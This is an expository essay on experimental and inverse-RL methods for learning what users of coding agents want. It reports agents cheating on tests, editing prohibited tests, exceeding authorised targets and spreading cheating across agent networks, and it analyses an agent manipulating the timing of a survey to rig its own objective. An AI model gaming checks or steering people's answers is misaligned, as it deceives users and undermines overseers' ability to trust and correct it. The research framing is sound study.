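The newest models do better on some of these tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that rule-breaking generally increased with successive model releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, when facing difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. Yet *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work, concluded that current frontier models are still highly prone to cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

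In all these experiments, researchers have to decide what people want before they start. For example, *Building to the Test* (2026) gives the agent a working program to reproduce in another framework, so the correct behaviour is whatever the original program does. It then varies whether the agent learns which of 222 hidden checks it has failed. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, the researchers decided that the specification should take priority when it conflicts with the tests. An agent with a cheating rate of zero would still disappoint users who care only about getting the tests to pass so that they can release their software.

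To learn about users, the deployer has to show *them* the conflict. The deployer could use the altered tasks for this, since each one can yield a pair of patches like those in the task with weak tests. But users may treat an obviously absurd test differently from one their own colleagues wrote.

### Randomising in the middle of a task

So far, each job or person has received one condition. But an agent makes many decisions during a job, and the deployer may want to know which of them would benefit from a check by a person or another model. Old logs are a poor guide to this because, if reviewers step in mostly when an agent is struggling, the runs they check will fail more often and checking will look harmful.

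*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) solves this by randomising at every eligible decision. For example, each time an agent proposes an action, a new coin flip determines whether a reviewer checks it before the agent acts. Mobile health researchers use the same design, called a micro-randomised trial, to test prompts they send patients during the day.

Let $H_t$ be everything recorded before decision $t$, and let $\pi$ be the rule for later interventions. The effect of intervening at that decision is

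$$b(h;\pi)=E\big[Y_t(1;\pi)-Y_t(0;\pi)\mid H_t=h\big],$$

where $Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the final outcome with the intervention and $Y_t(0;\pi)$ is the outcome without it. The rule $\pi$ is part of the definition because a check may be worth less if another one will follow soon. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect of one check when later checks remain random, its effect when no more follow, and the total effect of a policy such as checking every cancelled order.

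These effects can be identified under four assumptions. The recorded run must match the potential run for the interventions it received. Given the recorded history, assignment must not depend on how the run would turn out, which the coin flip guarantees. Every intervention that a policy calls for must have had some chance of being assigned. Finally, one run must not affect another.

One experiment used both the impossible coding tasks and versions of them with sound tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, an agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9), when one attempt remained. The intervals overlap, so the evidence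 that the effect grew is suggestive but not conclusive. The effect was 5.7 points when the agent was close to passing all the tests and 0.3 points when it passed fewer than half of them.

The same randomised runs can be used to evaluate many policies. In a simulated shop where an agent handles customers' orders, Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the benefit of nine different review policies. They then tried each policy directly in 456 runs. For eight of the nine, the direct result fell within the predicted interval. Predicting a policy's benefit this way requires the right form for the model of the effects, but estimating the effect of a single check while later checks are still random does not. The intervals also aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, and the agents ran on relatively small models.

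These experiments used the benchmark's criteria for success. A deployer studying users' objectives could randomise what it shows *users* at each step, such as the changed code or only the test results, and record which patches they accept. This would show when seeing the code affects whether users accept a patch.

### Changing incentives on a few jobs

A deployer may not want to randomise everything. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes randomising a small fraction of an agent's tasks. Su treats the agent's computing budget, permissions and rewards for verified success as incentives, and asks how much the agent's results respond to each.

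We can't measure the effect of an incentive from ordinary logs because the system sets incentives according to the task. If it gives the largest budgets to the hardest jobs, large budgets will be associated with failure, just as Ben's hard jobs made him look strict. Su therefore suggests raising or lowering one incentive at a time, typically by 25%, on randomly chosen tasks of similar complexity and value. The measure of response is an elasticity, the percentage change in the return on computing costs divided by the percentage change in the incentive. If a 25% larger budget raises the return by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2.

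No one has yet tried this in a live product. Su's evidence comes from a simulation and 240 runs with real language models. In those runs, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources where the task needed them raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost.

The return in this calculation depends on the deployer's estimate of how much each success is worth. The experiment can show that a larger budget produces more successes, but not whether users value them as much as the deployer thinks. To test this, the deployer could randomise what *users* face, for instance by making a thorough repair slightly slower on 2% of jobs and seeing how many users still ask for one.

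### Looking for causes in data that nobody randomised

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons they already have. In this data, longer answers may win because people like length or because better answers tend to be longer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate real causes of preference from features like length and flattery without collecting new data.

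Their model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts, one meant for the causes of preference and the other for everything irrelevant. Training pushes the causal part to predict people's choices while carrying as little other information as possible. A second predictor learns to predict those choices from the irrelevant part, and training adjusts the representation so that this predictor fails. The final reward uses only the causal part. Yang and colleagues report that their reward models are more accurate on mathematics and dialogue and less sensitive to length and flattery.

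That is useful, but the data can't guarantee that the "causal" part is actually causal, because training rewards it for containing whatever helps predict choices. If length predicts choices in the data and nothing else carries the same information, training will favor putting length in the causal part, whether or not it caused anyone's choice. In the extreme case where every good answer is long and every bad one is short, no method could separate length from quality using the comparisons alone.

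To test whether the length of an explanation affects which patch users choose, the deployer could attach a long explanation to one randomly chosen patch in each pair and a short explanation to the other. If users choose the patch with the long explanation 60% of the time, the length caused the excess over 50%. This result doesn't show whether length belongs in the intended objective, because users may want detailed explanations, or a long explanation may make them overestimate the patch. To tell which, the deployer needs a different comparison, such as between users' first choices and their choices after running the code.

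### When earlier results decide later assignments

Adaptive experiments learn faster by using early results to choose later conditions, but this can bring confounding back. Suppose an early pilot favoured long explanations. In week one, the deployer shows long and short explanations to 50 users each, and users accept 50% of patches with either kind. In week two, it shows the long ones to 90 users and the short ones to 10. That week's jobs happen to be easier, and users accept 70% of patches with either kind. Pooling the two weeks gives acceptance rates of

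$$\text{long: } \frac{25+63}{140}=63\%,\qquad \text{short: } \frac{25+7}{60}=53\%.$$

The gap is false, because most of the long explanations went out in the easy week. The deployer can correct it because it knows the assignment probabilities. Inverse-probability weighting divides each result by the chance that the user had of getting that condition. An acceptance in week one counts as $1/0.5=2$. In week two, it counts as $1/0.9$ for a long explanation and $1/0.1=10$ for a short one. Dividing the weighted totals by all 200 users gives

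$$\text{long: } \frac{25\times2+63/0.9}{200}=60\%,\qquad \text{short: } \frac{25\times2+7\times10}{200}=60\%.$$

Simple averages can be biased even if nothing changes over time. Athey and Imbens explain in *Designing Complex Experiments* that an option that does badly at first gets fewer later trials, so its unlucky early results keep a large share of its average. Suppose the deployer tries a new version of the agent on one user, and users accept its patches exactly half the time. If the first user accepts, the next user gets the new version with probability 0.8, and if not, with probability 0.2. Over many repetitions, the simple average of the new version's results is 42.5%, not 50%, because it usually gets a second trial after an acceptance, when another result can lower its average, but not after a rejection, when another result can raise it. Weighting the second user's result by $1/0.8$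 or $1/0.2$, and then averaging over both users, gives 50% again.

This correction makes the estimate right on average but very noisy, because a single acceptance after a bad start counts as five. The deployer can reduce the noise by predicting each result and applying the weights only to the prediction errors, as Sawarni and colleagues do for their single-check estimates. Because the deployer knows the assignment probabilities, the estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are poor, provided they come from other runs.

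Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail after adaptive assignment, because the early results affect both the estimate and its precision. Athey and Imbens describe weights that change during the experiment to stabilise the variance, which makes the usual intervals valid again. Weighting cannot help if a condition had no chance of being chosen. A greedy rule that always picks the most informative task gives every other task zero probability, so the deployer should give each condition it may later want to compare some chance of being chosen.

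A deployer who trusts the softmax model can instead update beliefs about users' weights in the usual way, without inverse-probability weights. This is valid if the model is correct and the selection rule used only logged data, because the chance that someone with given weights will choose a patch doesn't depend on why the deployer showed it to them. But if the model leaves something out, such as the easier jobs in week two, the deployer can mistake its effect for a difference in users' wishes.

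The simplest safeguard is to use separate data for choosing and for measuring. Athey and Imbens give an example from New York's Department of Finance, which wanted to know which emails would get drivers to pay or dispute what they owed. An adaptive pilot narrowed down the designs, and the main experiment randomly assigned about 22,000 drivers to receive emails based on two of them or the control version. A deployer can likewise search adaptively for task contrasts that separate the rival objectives, then give the best ones to a fresh random sample of users.

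## What if people do not behave as the model assumes?

Suppose a developer keeps accepting patches that pass the tests but leave the bug in place, even after watching the program fail. Under the softmax model, the only explanation is that they care about the tests. But they may want the bug fixed and have misunderstood what they saw, or they may habitually accept any patch that passes. Random assignment doesn't help, because it can't show why people choose as they do. To infer a reward from choices, the deployer has to assume something about how people make them.

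### Every reward fits some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into policies and contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly must find a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Such a pair exists for every reward, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

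Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three useless explanations do very well whatever people do:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists their actions.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
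- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest.

The proof is that any explanation that fits, including the right one, already contains the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces that policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of these three, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

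The right explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to include facts like these. The claim that the right explanation is longer is a conjecture, but the result about the useless explanations is proved, given a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly.

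New environments don't solve the problem either. Someone who perfectly maximises $R$ and someone who perfectly minimises $-R$ take the same actions everywhere, because the action with the highest value under $R$ always has the lowest value under $-R$. Softmax choosers are also indistinguishable in this way, because changing the sign of both the reward and $\sigma$ leaves $e^{Q/\sigma}$, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. Setting $\sigma=1$ therefore fixes a unit and also assumes that $\sigma$ is positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose what they value more.

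An agent that made no assumptions could not rule out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if every reward remains possible, then for any policy the agent follows, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Assumptions that settle the question

Observations alone can't supply the missing assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. We make such assumptions about each other constantly. If a friend runs for a train and misses it, we conclude that they wanted to catch it and were too slow. People often agree on these judgements, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as roughly rational.

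The mild assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones is enough to rule out the reversed reward. The softmax model assumes much more, because it gives an exact formula for how often people choose each option.

A deployer can also build people's known biases, such as risk aversion or impatience, into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) review methods for doing this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and making the model more accurate reduced them. This is encouraging, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will write down an error-free model outside very narrow settings.

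The deployer could also learn the planner from data. The impossibility result applies when the planner and the reward must both be inferred from the same behaviour, so the deployer needs a second source of data. It could hold a contest with a prize for choosing the most patches that fix the bug, and see what mistakes developers make when they clearly want repairs. It could then allow for those mistakes when it interprets their ordinary choices. This assumes that developers make the same mistakes at work as in a contest. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

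Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, where she wants either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She calls, which fits both motives. If she called because she estimated from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confident play suggested that he would probably win, she wants to lose. But an observer who could inspect her reasoning would still have to work out which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour. A deployer can't inspect developers' reasoning, but it can record whether they opened the changed code before accepting a patch.

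### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for softmax choosers, a wrong noise level is the only error in the assumed model of choice that always preserves the learned reward's ranking of policies. If the deployer assumes a noise level of $\sigma=1$ when it is really 2, every difference in reward comes out half as large, but the order stays the same. The error can still matter when the deployer adds up the rewards of different people, since someone whose choices are twice as noisy then counts half as much.

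The requirements are looser if the deployer only wants the best policy for the environment it observed. Skalse and Abate show this for a variant of the softmax model in which people value the future as if they would choose perfectly from then on. A deployer using that variant finds the best policy as long as people take every action at least sometimes and the best one most often, whatever the exact formula for their choices. By contrast, a model that assumes people never make mistakes is not robust to any error in its assumptions about behavior.

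Even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can have a large effect on the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2022 they had presumed that the effect would be slight. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated.

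In the two-state example, suppose people get a reward of 0.5 whenever their action leads to state 2, so 62% choose that action. Their discount factor is 0.9, but the deployer assumes 0.89. The deployer's data then also fit a reward that adds 100 for being in state 1 and subtracts 89 for going there, because these cancel at 0.89. At the real 0.9, the later 100 is worth 90, so an agent with this reward will go to state 1, which people like less, because it gains 1 each time it goes there and only 0.5 when it goes to state 2.

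The damage depends on the size of the hidden term, here 100, which the data do not limit. If the deployer had good reason to think that the hidden term was no larger than 1, the false gain would be 0.01 and the agent would still choose correctly. A second environment also limits the damage because the deployer can use it to measure the hidden term. If people have the uneven reward and their discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.6, 57% of them leave state 1. A deployer who thinks the discount factor dropped to 0.5 infers that state 1 is worth 0.75 more than state 2, when the true difference is 1.

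Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed choices can correspond to opposite rewards, but confusing those rewards may do little harm. For example, users who prefer repaired programs by 0.01 choose them 50.25% of the time, and users with the opposite preference choose them 49.75% of the time. The distance measure ignores how strongly people care, so it places these two rewards as far apart as possible. Yet if an agent confused them, each user would lose only 0.01 in reward per patch.

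*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reaches a more favourable result for a learner that observes several environments and knows both the relevant features and a limit on the size of the reward. If people's behaviour is slightly worse than optimal under the model, the learned reward causes an extra loss proportional to that shortfall. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but never remove the extra loss.

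### Impatience and mistaken beliefs

Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight such as $1/(1+t)$, so their preferences can reverse as time passes. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later is $30$. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it looks worthwhile. After the person has paid, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so the person goes home without exercising.

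Someone who doesn't foresee that they will keep putting off using a membership buys it and never uses it. An observer who assumes constant discounting would have to conclude that this person enjoys buying memberships. Someone who does foresee the problem never joins and appears not to want the benefit.

Knowing the true discount function doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment that must end within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of such people leaves the reward too ambiguous to predict what they would do with a different discount factor, unless that factor gives the next step the same weight as the true function does. A deployer who wants the agent to serve people's long-run interests therefore needs evidence besides their behaviour in such an environment.

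Even a careful experiment can give the wrong result if people hold mistaken beliefs. In the binary search described earlier, a developer chose between a workaround worth 0.3 and a repair with a stated chance of success. Suppose the developer distrusts the agent and treats every stated chance as half as large. They then attempt the repair only when the stated chance is above 60%, so the search values the workaround at 0.6 instead of 0.3, even though the developer's answers are all consistent with one another.

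The deployer may also lack information that people had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records can omit things the doctor saw, which makes sensible treatment look like a mistake. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. If even those changes are large, this suggests that the record, the model or the doctor is wrong, but doesn't show which.

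The opposite problem is that people overlook information the deployer assumes they used. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on a road with ice patches, and notes that some sensible reward may still fit their behaviour well. A driver who didn't notice the ice acts like one who doesn't mind it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats behaviour as only partly identifying an agent's beliefs about the world, as well as its reward. To separate beliefs from rewards, a deployer can change what people know without changing the consequences, for instance by pointing out the ice to a random half of the drivers.

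### Why the objective has to stay the same

Suppose developers review 30% of patches while the deployer scans every patch for security flaws. The scan is part of the reason they review so few, so if the deployer drops it and expects the rate to stay at 30%, it will probably be wrong. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. As Cao and colleagues explain, people's best decisions depend on the conditions they face, so a new policy changes the patterns that economists measured under the old one.

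The classic example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. People changed their behaviour once governments tried to use this apparent trade-off.

The remedy is to look for something that underlies the pattern of behaviour and stays the same when the pattern changes. Rawat and Rust describe this as the reason to infer preferences at all, since preferences allow predictions about policies with no close precedent. The deployer can then use how much developers dislike reviewing and how much they fear a security flaw to predict how often they will review patches without the scan. However, this replaces the assumption that behaviour is invariant with the assumption that the reward is, and the reward can change too.

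The weights users give to tests and repairs may change with the context. Suppose users give each a weight of 1 on ordinary tasks, but on the task with weak tests the visible flaw alarms them, and they raise the weight on repairs to 3. The ordinary tasks show that the two weights sum to 2, and the new task shows a difference of $1-3=-2$. If the deployer assumes the weights are the same in both contexts, it calculates 0 for tests and 2 for repairs, which no user holds in either context. It then wrongly concludes that users don't care about tests.

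One more comparison on the same task would expose the error. Users would choose between a patch that passes and fixes the bug and one that only passes. The estimated weights predict that 88% will choose the first, but with a weight of 3 on repairs, 95% will. The deployer can then use a separate reward for each context. That is safer but requires more data, because choices in one context no longer help to identify the weights in the other.

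### When the experiment changes what people want

Users who have seen several hidden bugs in an experiment may start to care more about them, or may just get better at spotting them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even research on people's mistakes has assumed that their policy stays fixed over time. The paper instead studies people who are still learning. People have the most to learn on unfamiliar tasks, which are often the most informative.

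The deployer can check for lasting changes by returning some users to the original task at the end. If they choose as they did before, the experiment probably had no lasting effect, though their aims may still have been different while it ran. If their choices have changed, the deployer can show another group the same bugs without asking them to make any choices. That would show whether seeing the bugs is enough to cause the change, but it would not distinguish between people learning something and coming to want something new.

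Armstrong and Mindermann use manipulative advertising to show how hard the last distinction is to draw. A system shows people an advert, they buy the product, and the system concludes that they really like it. Either they always wanted the product in that situation, or their wishes never changed and the advert led them to act against those wishes, and their behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward badly. An agent that is unsure which description is right may still prefer to override people if the wishes it can give them are easy enough to satisfy.

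An agent has the strongest incentive to manipulate users' answers when it pursues an objective that it is still learning. Suppose a coding agent thinks users are equally likely to want quick patches or thorough repairs. By its own measure, it can score 10 if the answer is quick patches and 4 if it is thorough repairs, so it expects to score 7 if it asks honestly. If it can get everyone to answer "quick", perhaps by asking just before a deadline, it expects to score 10.

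Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg analyse this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards an objective that is easier to pursue. They call it uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, and prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. A survey is neither if the agent can time it to suit itself. The deployer can at least fix the survey's timing and wording in advance so that the agent can't choose them.

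### When people know what the results are for

Participants may also respond to what they think the deployer will do with the results. Suppose a team would need 10 hours to adapt its scripts to a new version of the agent, and would then save 2 hours a week. In a four-week trial the team would save only 8 hours, so it doesn't adapt them. But if it sees a 50% chance that a good result will keep the version going for another ten weeks, it expects to save 18 hours and adapts the scripts. The trial then measures people's expectations about the deployer as well as the value of the new version.

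Chemla and Hennessy (2016), in *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, analyse this effect with a model of firms that invest under a limit on pollution. A randomised trial relaxes the limit for some firms, and the government may use the results to set future limits. No firm is large enough to affect the results, so none has a reason to change its behaviour to influence them. But firms still invest according to the limits they expect, and those expectations depend on how the government will use the trial. The evidence is therefore free of this distortion only if the government can't or won't act on it.

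Lucas was concerned that measurements made under an old policy go wrong under a new one. Here, the expected policy distorts the measurement during the experiment, and random assignment doesn't remove the distortion because firms in both groups anticipate the policy. Subtracting one group's response from the other's removes it only under strict conditions on the costs of investment. The distortion can even hide the strongest responses. A firm whose industry gains a great deal from pollution may hardly invest during the trial if it expects the government to learn the size of that gain and then tighten the limit.

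A deployer could announce a firm end date and keep to it, but it would then learn only how people respond to a temporary change. It could also ask participants what they expect to happen and include the answers in its model. Small deployments carry another risk, which Chemla and Hennessy leave out of their model: a large customer can sway the result. It might reject every slow repair during the trial, even good ones, so that the deployer abandons them.

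### How an experiment can test its own assumptions

One environment can't test the softmax model, because any set of choice probabilities can be fitted by some reward, as long as every action has a nonzero probability. With two environments, the choices can contradict the model. In the two-state example, the two environments give four equations of rank three, so one combination of the equations contains no unknowns, and the choice probabilities must satisfy it if the model is right. Economists call this an overidentifying restriction.

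Here it takes a simple form. Staying in both states leads to state 1 once and state 2 once, and so does switching in both. If we add up the log-odds of staying in the two states, the values of the future therefore cancel, whatever the discount factor. What remains is

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{stay}|1)}{\pi(\text{switch}|1)}+\log\frac{\pi(\text{stay}|2)}{\pi(\text{switch}|2)}=\frac{r(1,\text{stay})+r(2,\text{stay})-r(1,\text{switch})-r(2,\text{switch})}{\sigma}.$$

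The right side contains only the reward and the noise, so if those are the same in both environments, the sum on the left must also be the same.

In the table, people split evenly in the first environment, where the sum is zero. The deployer then tries to lower the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5.

| What is really going on | Leave state 1 | Leave state 2 | New sum | What the deployer concludes |
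|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven reward, and the model is right | 60% | 40% | 0 | Uneven reward |
| Flat reward, but the change makes state 2 more attractive by 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0 | Uneven reward |
| Uneven reward, but choices become twice as noisy | 55% | 45% | 0 | Half as uneven |
| Uneven reward, but the discount factor doesn't really change | 50% | 50% | 0 | Indifference |
| Flat reward, but the change makes switching more attractive by 0.3 | 57% | 57% | −0.6 | Something is wrong |

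With 400 choices in each state and environment, the difference between the two environments' sums has a standard error of about 0.2, so the last row would lead to a clear rejection. A rejection means at least one assumption is false but doesn't show which one. People may be restless because the conditions are new, their aims may have changed, or they may misunderstand what switching does. If the sum returns to zero after a few weeks, novelty is a likely cause. The deployer shouldn't just discard the second environment and trust the first, because the first hasn't passed any test.

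The three middle rows show why passing is weak evidence. In each, the model is false and the deployer reaches the wrong conclusion, but the errors cancel in the only combination the experiment can check.

More environments provide more checks. As counted earlier, each environment supplies $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities for $n$ states and $k$ actions, and the reward has $nk-1$ unknowns apart from the constant. If $E$ environments identify the reward, the number of restrictions left over is

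$$E\,n(k-1)-(nk-1).$$

In the two-state example, two environments give one restriction and three environments give three restrictions. Suppose the deployer adds an environment with a discount factor of 0.7. The uneven reward predicts that 55% will leave state 1. If the new conditions again make state 2 more attractive by 0.4, 60% will leave, which shows that the model in the second row is false. The third row still passes the test if choices are equally noisy in both new environments, and the fourth still passes if neither change actually affects the discount factor.

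The deployer should therefore choose checks that can detect particular failures. For example, it can test whether choices have become noisier by including a pair of patches whose difference in value it already knows. However many environments it tries, the deployer cannot rule out some false models. Any choice is consistent with a noise level that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, or with the theory that people are perfectly consistent in pursuing the opposite of what they want.

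## What limits experiments in a live deployment?

Even if people choose exactly as the softmax model assumes, a deployer has to observe enough choices to detect a difference. Collecting these choices on a live product takes time, involves people who didn't ask to take part, and may end when somebody updates the deployed model.

### How many tasks are enough?

Say users approve 60% of patches from the current coding agent and would approve 65% from a new version. A deployer who gives each task to one version at random needs about

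$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{error}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks in each arm, the group that gets one version. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two approval rates. The other two numbers come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

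$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.2275)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}470.$$

A difference half as large would need about four times as many tasks.

The two versions may differ only on tasks where rival objectives call for different patches. If those make up 1% of ordinary work, the deployer has to wait for about 290,000 tasks to collect the 2,940 informative ones it needs across both arms. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes more than nine months, whereas staging the informative tasks takes three days.

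Waiting also works only if the deployer can recognise the informative tasks when they arrive. Otherwise, the deployer has to average over all tasks, which shrinks a 5-point difference in 1% of them to 0.05 points. Detecting a difference that small takes about 15 million tasks per arm.

A sharper contrast reduces the number of choices needed even further. On the task with weak tests, users who care only about repairs have a 12% chance of choosing the patch that merely passes the tests, while users who weigh tests and repairs equally have a 50% chance. Twelve choices, each by a different user, are enough to tell these cases apart with 80% power.

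The formula suits yes-or-no outcomes such as approval. Hours or money saved are harder to analyse because a few very large jobs can dominate the average. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) simulated trials of a treatment that helped a few people a great deal but had an average effect of zero. Standard tests should have produced false positives in 5% of these trials, but did so in 14% of trials with 25 people per arm and 6% of those with 500.

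### What counts as one observation?

Tasks from the same user aren't independent, since some people approve nearly everything. If each user gets one version for all their tasks, the deployer has to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's answers. Twenty tasks per user and a correlation of 0.05 give a design effect of 1.95. The same formula applies to whole teams, although answers from different people in a team usually resemble each other less.

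| What the deployer assigns | Tasks per unit | Average correlation | Tasks per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 1 | none | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| Users | 20 | 0.05 | 2,860 | 143 |
| Teams of ten users | 200 | 0.02 | 7,310 | 37 |

Collecting more tasks from the same users soon stops helping. If the correlation between tasks from the same user is 0.05, one user never provides more information than 20 independent tasks would, however much they use the agent.

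The deployer can instead assign each of a user's tasks to a version at random. A lenient user then raises approval in both arms, so the effect of leniency cancels out. About 1,400 tasks per arm are enough if the new version helps everyone equally. But each user sees both versions, and a bad patch from one may make them suspicious of the other.

With only a few units, random assignment can also leave the arms unbalanced. If a company has three large teams and three small ones and gives the new version to three of the six at random, all the large teams have a 10% chance of ending up in the same arm. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, compare such an experiment to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, so that the shots are unbiased but never hit the target. Pairing similar teams and randomising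 within each pair prevents the worst imbalances.

When an experiment compares ways of training an agent, the experimental unit is the training run. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions alone with one that added a bonus when a decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the content of each model's reasoning affected its decisions.

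The three models trained with the plain reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the three trained with the bonus scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each score was statistically significant across the test items. But a researcher who trained only one model with each reward could have found the bonus ahead by 0.18 or behind by 0.047, depending on the seeds. The averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so the six runs don't show that the bonus had any effect.

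The same problem arises if a deployer trains one coding agent to pass tests and another to repair bugs. A million users can show which of these two models people prefer, but the deployer has to train several models with each reward to find out which reward generally produces the better agent.

### When one unit affects another

The calculations so far assume that each unit responds only to its own condition, an assumption that interference violates. For example, half of a company's developers might get a version that makes thorough repairs to code everyone shares. Approval starts at 60%. Having the new version adds 4 points, and colleagues' repairs add up to 6 more, in proportion to the share of colleagues who have it. With half the company using it, approval is 67% among those developers and 63% among the rest. The experiment shows a gain of 4 points, but giving the version to everyone would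 raise approval by 10 points, from 60% to 70%.

Competition has the opposite effect. If the new version only moves its patches to the front of the maintainers' queue, its users gain at the expense of everyone else, and the gain disappears once all users have it. Deaton and Cartwright give an example in which fertiliser helps the farmers in a trial but harms farmers as a group when all of them use it, because larger harvests lower the price.

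Interference can be very strong among AI agents that read one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in all. The largest used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours while it worked on a problem with a faulty test. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

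Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network, so differences in how easy the problems were to cheat on may explain part of that gap. The comparison between whole networks is stronger evidence that agents influence one another. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the other agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. But that comparison covers only 12 networks, although more than 2,000 agents took part.

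If a deployer tests two versions of an agent in one shared workspace, each version could therefore change how the other behaves. Even honest work can influence other agents. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

### Assigning whole groups, or starting at different times

One remedy is cluster randomisation, which gives everyone in a team, code repository or network the same version. Most interference then stays inside one arm. How well this works depends on who is connected to whom. In half of Vaid's networks, the agents formed a 16-by-16 lattice in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. If we divide the lattice into four square blocks, 36 of the 64 agents in each block have no neighbour in another block. In the other networks, where Vaid shuffled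 the links, the same would be true of only about one agent in 4,000.

Clusters also reduce precision (see the table above). Cheating reached 34% of agents in the shuffled networks and 26% in the lattices, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the new version, and the deployer randomly picks the week each team starts. Each week, the deployer can compare teams that have the version with those still waiting, and each team with its own past. This helps when a company intends to give the change to everyone, or can't easily take it back. Clinical researchers use a similar plan called a stepped-wedge design. According to Athey and Imbens, that design assumes the effect doesn't change with time since the start. If developers need a month to get used to a new agent, the simple comparison mixes beginners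 with experienced users. Interference can also remain, because a team that is still waiting may use code that another team's new agent has repaired.

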